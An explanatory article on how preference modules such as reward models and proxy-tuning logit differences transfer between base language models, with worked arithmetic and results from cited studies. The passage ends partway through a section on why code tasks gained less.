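# Portability of preference modules across different base language models

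## What is a preference module, and what does it mean to move one?

A language model trained only on bulk text can continue almost any document, but it makes a poor assistant. Developers therefore tune it, training it further to make its answers more helpful, safer or closer to what a particular user likes. Tuning usually changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so the result is tied to that model. A preference module is a separate component that is trained to distinguish better outputs from worse ones and steers a language model towards the better ones. Because it is separate, a developer can remove it from one model and try it on another. Portability is the degree to which it still works on the new model.

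The need to move a preference module arises when a team has tuned one model and a better base model, without that tuning, comes out. Chijiwa, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025), in *Portable Reward Tuning*, note that every such model goes out of date, so tuning has to be repeated with each replacement. Tuning also takes longer on larger models. In reinforcement learning, a model generates practice answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, point out that the model being trained has to generate all those answers itself, and larger models generate more slowly. Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, call the alternative "successive model transfer", in which the new model inherits what the old one gained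 from tuning.

Copying a preference module's tuned weights to a new base model tends to fail. *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) studied phones that learn a user's habits through an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the layers of a fixed model. The number and type of layers changed between Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, two generations of Alibaba's open models, so the old adapter no longer fitted. Falling back on the vendor's non-personal adapter lowered accuracy at tagging films by 15.4 points on one upgrade and 12.1 on another. *Heirloom* also tested an update that kept the architecture and changed only the weights, through further training. The two models in this case share a lineage, meaning that they descend from the same chain of checkpoints, and the copied adapter loaded correctly. Accuracy still fell by 7.2 points, and 23% of the old model's correct answers changed.

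A preference module exchanges text or token scores with the language model without connecting to its layers, so a new architecture does not by itself break the connection. The source model is the language model whose outputs or weights developers used to train the module. The target model is the different language model to which a developer later applies the module.

### From logits to text

Language models work on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. A tokenizer cuts text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary and gives each one a number. From the tokens so far, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every entry in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

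$$P(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

where $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$ and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose only two tokens were in play, "Sure" with a logit of 2 and "Sorry" with a logit of 1. Their probabilities would be 73% and 27%. The software draws one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again until an end marker comes up. Seen this way a language model is a policy, a rule that gives a probability to each possible next token and, by multiplication, to each possible answer.

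Two models can have different vocabularies. Qwen3's has 151,936 entries and Qwen3.5's has 248,320, and Chen and colleagues note that the entries are also numbered differently. Unlike a module that takes plain text, a module that supplies one adjustment per vocabulary entry therefore needs a target model with the same vocabulary or some translation between the two vocabularies.

### Learning a score from pairs of answers

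The most familiar preference module is the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number for how good the answer is. People are bad at deciding whether an answer deserves 3.1 or 3.4 but fairly good at picking the better of two, so developers collect comparisons. *GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard recipe, in which the source model writes two answers to each prompt and a human labeller chooses one. The reward model typically starts as a copy of the source model, with a small added layer that outputs the score.

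The Bradley-Terry model links the scores to the choices. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives it in this form:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the answers, $r$ is the score, and the left-hand side is the probability that a labeller prefers $y_1$. If the reward model gives answer A a score of 2.0 and answer B a score of 0.5, the difference is 1.5, so the predicted probability that the labeller prefers A is $1/(1+e^{-1.5})$, or about 0.82. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability given to the labeller's choice. If the labeller chose A, the loss is 0.20 and the scores change little. If the labeller chose B, the loss is 1.70, and training raises B's score and lowers A's by much more.

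The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every score changes no predictions, and a 2.0 from one reward model can't be compared with a 2.0 from another. The finished module also depends on the source model, because the reward model starts from that model's weights and is trained on labellers' comparisons of that model's answers.

### What a module reads and returns

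Some modules, such as Bradley-Terry reward models and outcome reward models, score finished answers. An outcome reward model learns from answers marked right or wrong and estimates the probability that a solution is correct. These scorers need only text from the target model. The property they try to measure, such as whether a proof is correct, also does not depend on which model wrote the answer.

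Scoring unfinished answers is harder to carry over, and for value functions it is harder in principle. A process reward model scores each step of an unfinished solution. As Lambert explains, its labels record whether the step is correct, which need not mean that the solution is heading for the right answer. A value function estimates the reward to expect if a particular policy continues from this point. If a strong model correctly finishes a half-solved algebra problem nine times in ten and a weak model three times in ten, the true value of the same text is 0.9 for the strong model and 0.3 for the weak one. A value function that was perfect for its source model can therefore be wrong for the target, however familiar the text looks. In practice the distinction between the two types blurs, because developers can also label steps by letting a model complete the solution from each step and recording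 the result, which makes the labels depend on that model.

Other modules return an adjustment for every possible next token. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, build one from two small models, a tuned one (the expert) and the same model before tuning (the reference, which they call the anti-expert). At each position they subtract the reference's logits from the expert's and add the difference to the logits of a larger model. If the difference were −0.5 for "Sure" and +1.5 for "Sorry", the logits of 2 and 1 from the earlier example would become 1.5 and 2.5, and "Sorry" would now have the 73% probability that "Sure" had before. The implicit reward for an output is the logarithm of the ratio of the expert's probability to the reference's, which is positive wherever tuning made that output more likely. Chijiwa and colleagues and Xu and colleagues instead train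 a single model to produce the token rewards directly, so they need to run only one extra model instead of two.

### Where the module does its work

Training a reward model takes a lot of preference data, but the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) lists reuse across tasks among a reward model's advantages. A reward model can also be used at different stages of a language model's lifecycle.

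The simplest use of a preference module is to choose among samples. In best-of-N sampling, the target produces N answers, perhaps sixteen, and the software keeps the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the target, and if all sixteen answers are bad, the winner is bad too. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, describe a second weakness, that the winner may score highest because of an error in the reward model. When a learned reward is optimised hard enough, it keeps rising while true quality falls, which is called overoptimisation.

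Steering token by token intervenes earlier. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives the general rule, in which each candidate token receives the score

$$\log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{1:t-1}) + w\, r(x, y_{1:t})$$

The first term is the target model's own log-probability for the token $y_t$ after the text so far, $r$ is the module's score for the text with that token added, and $w$ is the weight given to that score. This requires $r$ to score unfinished answers, and Xu and colleagues object to using a scorer trained only on complete ones. An accurate alternative is to complete the answer for each candidate token and score the results, but with twenty candidates at each of 200 positions, a single reply would require 4,000 completions. Modules built for unfinished text or for next tokens don't need these extra completions.

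A module can also supply the reward for reinforcement learning, which trains the target to score higher on average. Training usually includes a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the target's output distribution has moved from its original one, to keep the target from changing too much. Afterwards the developer can switch the module off, since the preferences are now in the target's weights. The strength of the penalty is harder to carry over. Feng and colleagues observe that the size of an implicit reward depends on how strongly tuning pushed the source model, which nobody can recover from the finished models, so they adjust the penalty during training.

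### When the target writes differently

Suppose a reward model is trained on comparisons between answers from a source model that tends to write short, polite paragraphs. The target model writes terse bulleted lists and opens with the conclusion. The comparisons contained too few lists to teach the reward model how to rank one against another. If those few happened to be poor answers, it may give every list a low score, even an accurate one. This difference between the texts a module was trained on and the texts it later scores is called a distribution shift.

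Distribution shift can occur even when the base model stays the same. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats overoptimisation as a distribution shift, because the reward model learns from the starting policy's answers but then scores answers from a policy that moves further from that starting point during training. Moving a preference module to another model introduces the shift all at once.

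Style alone can distort the scores. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the top model on a standard ranking, and found that they systematically rewarded or penalised answers for resembling the style of particular language models. Removing one direction from the reward model's internal representation reduced a length bias, but this kind of fix did not work well for the sensitivity to style.

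A change in the form of reasoning does more damage. In *ReasonFlux-PRM*, Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied process reward models trained mostly on tidy, step-by-step solutions to the long thinking text of newer reasoning models, which includes branches, backtracking and corrections. They used each reward model to select the best 1,000 of 59,000 examples, then trained a 14-billion-parameter model on the selection. The examples chosen by Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B gave worse results than a random sample on all four tests, though on some only slightly. The strongest reward model's selection gave much better results than random. Its selections gave even better results on three of the four tests when it scored only the tidy final answers, which suggests that the unfamiliar form of the thinking text was part of the problem.

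Still, a module can stay accurate when it scores answers from an unfamiliar model. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a reward that was adjusted on answers from four models, so that its probabilities matched how often the answers were right, and then frozen. The experimenters used it to train a fifth model, Qwen3-1.7B. Over 100 training steps and 25,600 answers, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy. Yet an accurate reward does not guarantee a better model. In 57% of the groups of eight answers that training compared, the answers were all right or all wrong, so the reward had almost nothing to distinguish.

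### Three standards for a successful transfer

A transferred module must at least make the target model better than it is alone. A team deciding whether to upgrade will also want the result to beat the tuned source model, which the team already has and could keep using. The most demanding comparison is with tuning the target directly, which the transfer was meant to avoid.

Suppose the new model scores 50 out of 100 on a test, and 62 with the old module added. The old tuned model scores 58, and the new model scores 80 after its own full tuning. The transfer has clearly helped, and upgrading makes sense, but the result is still 18 points below full tuning. The table shows this invented case alongside two real ones.

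| Case | Target alone | Source's tuned model | Target after transfer | Target tuned directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 50 | 58 | 62 | 80 |
| Python problems, 7B module on a 70B target (Liu and colleagues) | 43.9 | 53.6 | 50.6 | 67.6 |
| AIME 2024 mathematics, 1.5B module on a 7B target (Feng and colleagues) | 56.7 | 51.3 | 63.1 | depends on training length |

On the Python problems, the transfer added 6.7 points to the large model's score, but the small tuned model still scored higher. For that task, a team would do better to keep the small 7-billion-parameter expert, which is also far cheaper to run. In the mathematics case, the target was already stronger than the tuned source model, so any gain would make it better than both original models. But a gain was not assured. When Feng and colleagues trained the target to imitate the tuned source model directly, its score fell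 to about 50.

Researchers often summarize such results as one ratio, and the choice of ratio matters. Liu and colleagues report the gap closed, which is the module's gain on the target divided by the gain from tuning that target directly. In the invented example, this is 12 out of 30, or 40%. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) uses the "performance gap recovered", which measures gains from the weaker supervising model's score instead of the untuned target's. With the old tuned model in that role, the same result is 4 out of 22, or 18%. On the Python problems, the gap closed is 28%, but the performance gap recovered would be negative.

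The performance of a directly tuned model depends on how long the tuning runs, so it is not a fixed baseline. Feng and colleagues found that their transfer beat direct reinforcement learning on the 7-billion-parameter target at an equal number of training steps, but this doesn't show what a longer direct run would reach. They also raised Qwen3-1.7B from 48.3 to 58.3 on the same mathematics test in about four hours on eight GPUs, which they describe as comparable to a direct run that took at least a week on 32 GPUs. The four hours exclude the earlier tuning of the small source model, so transfer saves the most compute for a team that already has that model or plans to reuse it several times.

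Users can also notice a change when average accuracy stays the same, because two models can both be right 70% of the time and still fail on different questions. Chen and colleagues therefore count negative flips, the questions that the old personal model got right and its replacement gets wrong.

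## Why could a module trained with one model work with another?

The theoretical case for portability rests on one formula, which splits a tuned model into its base model and a reward that describes what the tuning changed. If the two parts are separate, a developer can keep the reward and attach it to a new base model. The formula follows from the usual goal of preference tuning, which is to raise the average reward without moving the model too far from the base model.

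### The best policy under a KL penalty

Take one prompt and let $y$ range over all possible answers. The goal is the policy $\pi$ with the highest value of

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)}$$

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence from the base model, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive the solution in a few lines. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the task into minimising

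$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)} - \frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right]$$

Since $r(y)/\beta$ is the logarithm of $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the bracket is a single logarithm, that of $\pi(y)$ divided by $\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. The denominator would itself be a policy if its values summed to 1. They sum to some other number $Z$, so dividing by $Z$ gives a proper policy:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

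The quantity to minimise is now the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, minus $\log Z$. $Z$ does not depend on $\pi$, so only the KL divergence matters. It is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

The ideal tuned model multiplies each answer's probability under the base model by the exponential of the reward divided by $\beta$, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the base model gives two answers the same probability and their rewards are 1 and 0. With $\beta = 1$, the better answer becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other. With $\beta = 0.1$, the default in *Direct Preference Optimization*, it becomes about 22,000 times as likely.

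### Reading a tuned model backwards

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the two models:

$$r(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$$

Anyone with both models can therefore recover the reward, except for the last term, which is the same for every answer to the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues used this to train a language model directly on labellers' comparisons, without a separate reward model.

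*An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) points out that the same interpretation applies to any tuned model, whatever the tuning method. The implicit reward from the previous section is the log-ratio of the tuned model's probability to the base model's. If we put it into the formula for $\pi^*$ with $\beta$ set to 1, the base probabilities cancel, $Z$ equals 1, and the result is the tuned model. The tuning need not have involved an explicit reward. For example, Vicuna, one of the tuned models in the paper's experiments, learned by imitating conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT.

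Once the reward stands apart from the base model, a different base model can take the first one's place:

$$\pi_{\text{guided}}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{target}}(y)\;\frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{source}}(y)}$$

The symbol $\propto$ means "equal after rescaling to sum to 1". Proxy tuning, the logit arithmetic from the previous section, applies this formula to each next token, because adding logits multiplies probabilities. Chijiwa and colleagues replace the ratio with a directly trained reward.

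A choice among three tokens shows the arithmetic.

| | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source base model | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Tuned source model | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Ratio, tuned to base | 0.4 | 2 | 1 |
| Target base model | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Target times ratio | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Guided target (divided by 0.74) | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.41 |

C is the most probable option under the guided target, though not under either source model or the target alone. Tuning the source model lowered A's probability, raised B's and left C's unchanged. B had a probability of only 10% under the target alone, so doubling it wasn't enough to put B first, and C came out ahead because A had fallen.

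Whether this is a success depends on why the target gave B so little probability. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the favourable case by asking where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small tuned model gives its probability to places, as the question requires, but doesn't favour the right one. The large base model has the right facts but often continues with his year of birth. Multiplying the large model's probabilities by the small models' ratio removes the year, so the large model's knowledge determines the place. In the unfavourable case, B is the better answer but the target is bad at producing it, and the formula can't distinguish this from the favourable case.

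The strength of the guidance also matters. Doubling the log-ratios squares the ratios to 0.16, 4 and 1, and the guided probabilities become 0.12, 0.50 and 0.38, with B the most likely. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), who propose *PoEM*, a method for combining several tuned models, note that for whole answers, multiplying the log-ratios in this way has the same effect as lowering $\beta$. The algebra gives no reason to expect the strength that suited the source model to suit the target.

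### What the algebra leaves open

For a single choice from a fixed list, every step so far is exact. But the steps are exact for any pair of models, including pairs whose difference is useless, so they don't show that a transfer will help. A transfer will help only if the log-ratio measures the task rather than quirks of the source model, and stays accurate on the texts that the target model writes. Reweighting one token at a time also has to come close to reweighting whole answers.

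Some evidence suggests that log-ratios pick out the task. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) tuned a model on preferences between summaries of forum posts. They then changed the salary and the job level in a correct summary of a post about a job interview. The log-ratio changed at the tokens with the two errors and stayed much the same elsewhere, although the training data had only compared whole summaries. This was one hand-picked example, and the text was close to the training data.

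Other results suggest that the log-ratio also contains side effects of tuning. Hamidieh and colleagues tuned twenty copies of Qwen3-0.6B, each for a different measurable property of the text, such as formality or readability. The log-ratios of the twenty models varied along about half as many effective directions as the rewards did. Tuning for different properties evidently changes a model in overlapping ways, and a transferred log-ratio carries those shared changes with it. Hamidieh and colleagues also note that a trained model may fall short of the optimum for its reward, in which case the implicit reward describes what training achieved, which can differ from what the developers asked for.

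The result also depends on the reference distribution. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) observe in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* that a log-ratio against any reference distribution gives a reward for which the tuned model is optimal. In the three-token example, a reference that gave each token one third would produce ratios of 0.6, 1.8 and 0.6. The guided target would then be 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, making A the most likely token. Dividing by the source's own base model instead keeps the source's original leanings from counting as preferences.

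Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation*, tested whether the source of a difference between two models affects how well it transfers to a third. They trained a target, Qwen3-8B, using log-ratios between other models as the reward. With Qwen3-1.7B as the reference, a Qwen3-4B tuned by reinforcement learning raised the target's average score on eight mathematics benchmarks by 25.9 points. An untuned Qwen3-4B, which differed from the reference mainly in size, raised it by only 3.4 points, although the two log-ratios implied changes of similar magnitude. They conclude that differences from task training transfer, while differences from size alone barely do. The evidence for the second claim is weaker, because the models in two of the four untuned pairs differed by less than two points on the benchmarks, leaving little to transfer,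 and one of the other pairs raised the target's score by 8.2 points.

In the same experiments, the log-ratio between the tuned and untuned Qwen3-4B added 26.8 points to Qwen3-8B but took 1.7 points off Qwen2.5-7B, a model of the previous generation. When Wu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-3B as the reference instead of the untuned Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B gained 6.7 points. So Qwen2.5-7B could learn something from the tuned model, but not through the original log-ratio. One plausible reason is that the original log-ratio was unreliable on text written by a Qwen2.5 model, but the experiment doesn't separate this from other differences between the generations.

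### Reweighting tokens is not reweighting answers

The formula for $\pi^*$ applies to whole answers, and computing its $Z$ would require an infeasible sum over every answer the model could write. Mitchell and colleagues therefore apply the formula to one token at a time and rescale over the vocabulary at each step. This is an approximation for any answer longer than one token.

Tan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Beam Search as Test-Time Self-Distillation via Counterfactual Contexts*, work out what the approximation omits. Let $s$ be the text so far, $v$ a possible next token and $\rho$ the factor by which the module multiplies its probability. Sampling correctly from the reweighted whole answers requires

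$$P(v \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{target}}(v \mid s)\;\rho(v \mid s)\;F(s,v)$$

where $F$ is the average, over all the ways the target might continue after $v$, of the product of the later factors. It is large if $v$ leads to text that the module favours. Token-wise guidance sets $F$ to 1, which is exact only at the last token.

For the source model, this makes no difference. Multiplying the source's continuations by the ratios gives the tuned model's continuations, whose probabilities sum to 1, so $F$ is 1 everywhere. With another base model, the sum is different. In the three-token example, the target's probabilities times the ratios add up to 0.74. Token-wise guidance just divides by 0.74, whereas whole-answer reweighting would reduce the weight of the tokens that led to this position.

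The omission is easier to see in terms of future value. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues show that for an optimally tuned model

$$\beta \log\frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(v \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{source}}(v \mid s)} = r(s,v) + V(s') - V(s)$$

Here $s'$ is the text with $v$ added, and $V$ is the value of a position, meaning the expected reward from there on, minus the KL penalty. The log-ratio for a token therefore already takes into account the value of the text that follows. But that value assumes the source model writes the rest, and the target model may finish the same text better or worse.

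Suppose a solution can start with a bold opening, which leads to either an excellent or a poor answer, or a safe opening, which always leads to a middling one. Let $e^{r/\beta}$ be 9 for an excellent answer, 5 for a middling one and 1 for a poor one. The source base model picks each opening half the time and turns half its bold openings into excellent answers. The average of $e^{r/\beta}$ after a bold opening is then 5, the same as after a safe one. Ideal tuning therefore leaves the choice of opening at 50–50, so the log-ratio for both openings is zero.

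When this module is applied to a target that also picks each opening half the time but completes 90% of its bold openings well, the average factor after a bold opening becomes 8.2, so correct reweighting would choose the bold opening 62% of the time. For a target that completes only 10% of its bold openings well, the correct share is 26%. Token-wise guidance leaves the share at 50% in both cases. The module still helps by pushing the target towards the excellent ending after a bold opening, but it can't adjust the choice of opening to how often the target completes bold openings well.

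A related problem is that a reward model's score for the text so far includes no future value unless its developers trained the model to include it. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) shows that the missing sum over continuations changes with the text so far, so a developer cannot drop it as a constant. Adding such scores token by token amounts to dividing the optimal policy for texts of one length by a different policy, which is optimal for texts one token shorter.

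The size of the error is hard to determine in general. Tan and colleagues bound the gap between the approximate and correct next-token distributions, defined as the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of tokens. If no token's scaled reward exceeds 0.1 in size, the bound is about 0.76 with ten tokens left and above 0.99 with fifty left. Since the gap can never exceed 1, the bound is almost uninformative at the start of a long answer. As a partial remedy, they have the model write several candidate chunks and score each chunk as a whole, which reduces the bound on the accumulated error roughly in proportion to chunk length.

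Four models were tested, each guided by the contrast between its own probabilities after a text announcing excellent reasoning and after one announcing wrong reasoning. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, solved 64.0% of the competition mathematics problems in MATH500, compared with 57.0% using an ordinary search without the contrast. The gain shows that the contrast is useful, but not how large the approximation error is.

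Hamidieh and colleagues give more direct grounds for optimism. They combined the log-ratios of several tuned models token by token to predict the result of training on a mixture of their rewards. The prediction recovered most of the reward gained by real training, and its errors were often comparable to the difference between two training runs. The approximation can therefore work well over full answers. However, all the tuned models in each combination came from the same base model that they guided, so the experiments did not test the approximation on a new one.

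### Scores from different contexts

The term $\beta \log Z$ does not affect any choice made within one context. Adding 5 to all three log-ratios in the example would multiply all three products by 148, and rescaling would remove that factor. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if they differ only by an offset that depends on the prompt. They prove that equivalent rewards predict the same preferences and lead to the same optimal policy.

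The offset becomes a problem when someone compares scores across contexts. For example, both possible next tokens might be good at one position, with a reward of 2 each, and bad at another, with a reward of 0 each. Tuning has no reason to prefer either token at either position, so all four log-ratios are zero. The log-ratios show which token is better at a given position, but not which position is better. For the same reason, a fixed threshold, such as rejecting any answer that scores below zero, can be strict for one prompt and lax for another.

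Comparing complete answers to the same prompt is safe in principle. Adding up the log-ratios of all the tokens in an answer makes the values in the formula from *From r to Q* cancel in pairs, leaving the answer's total reward minus the value of the prompt. The prompt's value is the same for every answer, so it doesn't affect which one best-of-N sampling with an implicit reward selects.

When token rewards are trained directly, adding up the raw scores along an answer can also add up arbitrary offsets. The loss that Chijiwa and colleagues use does not change if the reward rises by the same amount for every possible next token, so each position can have a different offset. Subtracting the logarithm of the normaliser at each position removes the offsets, but requires running the source base model again.

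When scores must be compared across contexts, a common remedy is to centre them. Hamidieh and colleagues need to fit one set of weights to many prompts, so they subtract from each score the average for answers to the same prompt. Wu and colleagues do the same at each token position, subtracting the average over the target's possible next tokens. Centring makes the scores comparable as relative preferences, but it cannot recover how good the prompt or position itself was.

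### A guarantee for similar base models

Intuitively, a module should behave much as before if the new base model is close to the old one. Chijiwa and colleagues make this precise for a single next-token choice. Suppose the KL divergence from the source base model to the target base model is at most $\varepsilon$. Suppose also that the exponentiated reward never exceeds $C$ times its average under the base model. Then the two guided models are close as well:

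$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(\text{guided source} \,\|\, \text{guided target}\big) \;\le\; O(\sqrt{\varepsilon})$$

$O(\sqrt{\varepsilon})$ means that, for small $\varepsilon$, the bound is at most a constant times $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The proof splits the divergence into two parts, one due to the base models' different probabilities and the other to their different normalisers. The square root comes from Pinsker's inequality, which limits how much probabilities can differ between two distributions with a small KL divergence.

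The published argument for the first part has a gap. It replaces every reward in a sum with the largest one, which is only valid if no term in the sum is negative. In the three-token example, the sum is 0.54, above the supposed limit of 0.31. Bounding only the positive terms fixes this step, and the bound is still of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, but with a larger constant.

The guarantee is weak when the base models are far apart. In the three-token example, the base models are 0.16 apart in KL divergence and the guided models 0.24, so guidance moved them further apart. The repaired bound, with its constants written out, allows about 1.6. Because of its square root, the bound shrinks only about tenfold when the KL divergence between the base models shrinks a hundredfold. $C$ can also be large. Huang and colleagues note that rewards between 0 and $R$ keep the log-ratio within $R/\beta$, but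 with $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$ this still allows a $C$ of about 22,000. Small differences at each token also add up over an answer of several hundred tokens.

Even a tight bound would show only that the guided target is close to the guided source, which is in effect the old tuned model. That would reassure a user who fears that an upgrade will break answers that used to be right. It wouldn't show that the new model is better, and a team usually upgrades because it wants the new model to behave differently.

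The distance between base models also doesn't predict well which transfers succeed. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-8B gained 29.1 points from a log-ratio whose reference model was 1.23 away from it in KL divergence, while Qwen2.5-7B lost 1.7 points with a reference model only 0.34 away.

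## How well does the difference between a tuned and an untuned model carry over?

Logit arithmetic applies the formula from the previous section with no further training. At each token, the software runs three models on the same text and combines their logits:

$$z_{\text{guided}} = z_{\text{target}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{expert}} - z_{\text{reference}})$$

The strength factor $\alpha$ sets the weight given to the difference, and $\alpha = 1$ gives the plain rule. Researchers have mostly used the rule to carry the effect of tuning from a small model to a larger one in the same family. The larger model nearly always improves and usually beats the small tuned model, but on hard problems it rarely does as well as it would if tuned directly.

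### From removing toxicity to imitating tuning

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, used the rule to keep toxic language out of generated text. They tuned two copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The expert learned from online comments that no annotator had marked as toxic, and the reference from comments that at least half the annotators had marked as toxic. They then sampled 25 continuations for each of 10,000 harmless prompts. According to an automatic classifier, GPT-2 Large on its own wrote at least one toxic continuation for 52.0% of the prompts. With an expert and reference of the same size and $\alpha = 2$, the figure fell to 12.8%. With the smallest GPT-2 as expert and reference, it fell to 11.8%, though the text became less fluent. Human raters compared single continuations and judged the guided text less toxic than GPT-2's 10% more often than the reverse.

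Most of the effect came from steering away from the toxic model. The figure still fell to 19.1% when the untuned GPT-2 Large replaced the non-toxic expert, though the text was less fluent than with the full pair. Sampling directly from the non-toxic expert lowered it only to 46.4%. The full pair also reduced the share of prompts with a toxic continuation from 51.5% to 11.1% on GPT-3 Ada, which OpenAI offered only through an interface that returned the 100 most likely tokens.

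Mitchell and colleagues replaced the toxic model with the untuned one, which turns the difference into the implicit reward. They used this method, called emulated fine-tuning, to find out which abilities depend on the size of the base model and which on the size of the model that was tuned. With Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta, they added the 7B difference to the 70B base model and the 70B difference to the 7B base model. They did the same with Llama 1 and with Falcon, whose largest model has 180 billion parameters. They used GPT-4 to count factual errors in the answers and estimate how likely a critical user was to be satisfied.

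Adding the difference between a small tuned model and its untuned version to a large base model achieved nearly 70% of the gain in factual accuracy from the small tuned model to the large tuned one. Adding a large model's difference to a small base model mainly improved helpfulness. A large model therefore seems able to draw on its own knowledge when the module comes from a small model, but some of the helpfulness that tuning adds seems to depend on tuning a large model. GPT-4 scored the factual accuracy, and it agreed with crowdworkers on only 61% of a sample of 100 answers. When the researchers checked 30 of the disagreements, they agreed with GPT-4 on 77% of them.

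Mitchell and colleagues also combined the differences from two 7B models, one tuned to be helpful and the other to be harmless. Varying the weight of each difference during generation moved the answers smoothly between the two goals, and the trade-off was better with the 70B base model as the target than with the 7B one.

### Proxy-tuning on Llama 2

In 2024 Liu and colleagues tested the same rule, which they called proxy-tuning, as a replacement for tuning a large model. The expert was Llama-2-7B-Chat, Meta's tuned assistant, and the reference was the untuned Llama-2-7B. They added the difference between the two, with $\alpha = 1$, to the untuned 13B and 70B models. On average, this closed 91.1% of the gap between the untuned model and Meta's own Chat model at 13B, and 88.1% at 70B. The scores for the 70B model vary widely between tests.

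| Test | 70B untuned | 7B Chat | 70B guided | 70B Chat | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, open-ended instructions (% preferred to an older model's answers) | 3.7 | 82.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 97% |
| GSM, school word problems (% correct) | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 53% |
| ToxiGen (% toxic, lower is better) | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100% |
| TruthfulQA, misleading questions, multiple choice (% correct) | 42.3 | 55.9 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 65% |
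| TruthfulQA, open-ended (% true and informative) | 53.9 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 79.6 | 121% |

The average is high partly because the untuned model starts so low. Without worked examples in the prompt, it often fails to address the question, which the 7B Chat model has already learned to do. By the same formula, the 7B Chat model closes 76% of the gap without the 70B model. Combining the two adds between 3 and 9 points to the 7B Chat model's score on four of the tests, and nothing on ToxiGen, where its score is already perfect.

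GSM shows the largest shortfall, because it requires the model to get several steps of arithmetic right as well as attempt an answer. Liu and colleagues narrowed the gap with a more specialised expert, Llama-2-7B tuned on GSM's own training problems. The guided 70B model then scored 53.9, against 40.6 for the expert and 67.9 for a 70B model tuned on the same problems. With an expert tuned on trivia questions, the guided 70B model scored 62.7, close to the 63.1 from direct tuning. The guided models also picked up the format of the training data. More than 99.7% of their GSM answers put the result after four hash signs, a convention that only the expert had seen in tuning, so the rule can make a very unlikely token the most likely one.

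Open-ended TruthfulQA is the one test in the table where guidance beat direct tuning. The guided 70B model was truthful in 92.3% of its answers and the 70B Chat model in 85.8%, while both were informative about equally often. Liu and colleagues suggest that changing a model's weights can damage what it has learned, and that guidance avoids this. But the 70B Chat model scored 9 points higher on the multiple-choice version, which uses the same questions, and this casts some doubt on their explanation. The guided model's advantage may come more from how it phrases and qualifies its answers than from what it has learned.

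### Why code gained less

For programming, Liu and colleagues' expert was CodeLlama-7B-Python, which Meta made by training Llama-2-7B further on general code and then on Python. On CodexEval, a set of 164 Python tasks, a task counts as solved if at least one of ten attempts passes the tests. The expert alone scored 68.9. The guided 13B model scored 65.7, 32 points above the untuned 13B model but below the expert. The guided 70B model scored 70.7, about three tasks more than the expert, while the directly tuned 70B model scored 89.2. On DS-1000, the source of the Python scores in the first section, both guided models scored below the expert.

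To explain this, Liu and colleagues regroup the same sum:

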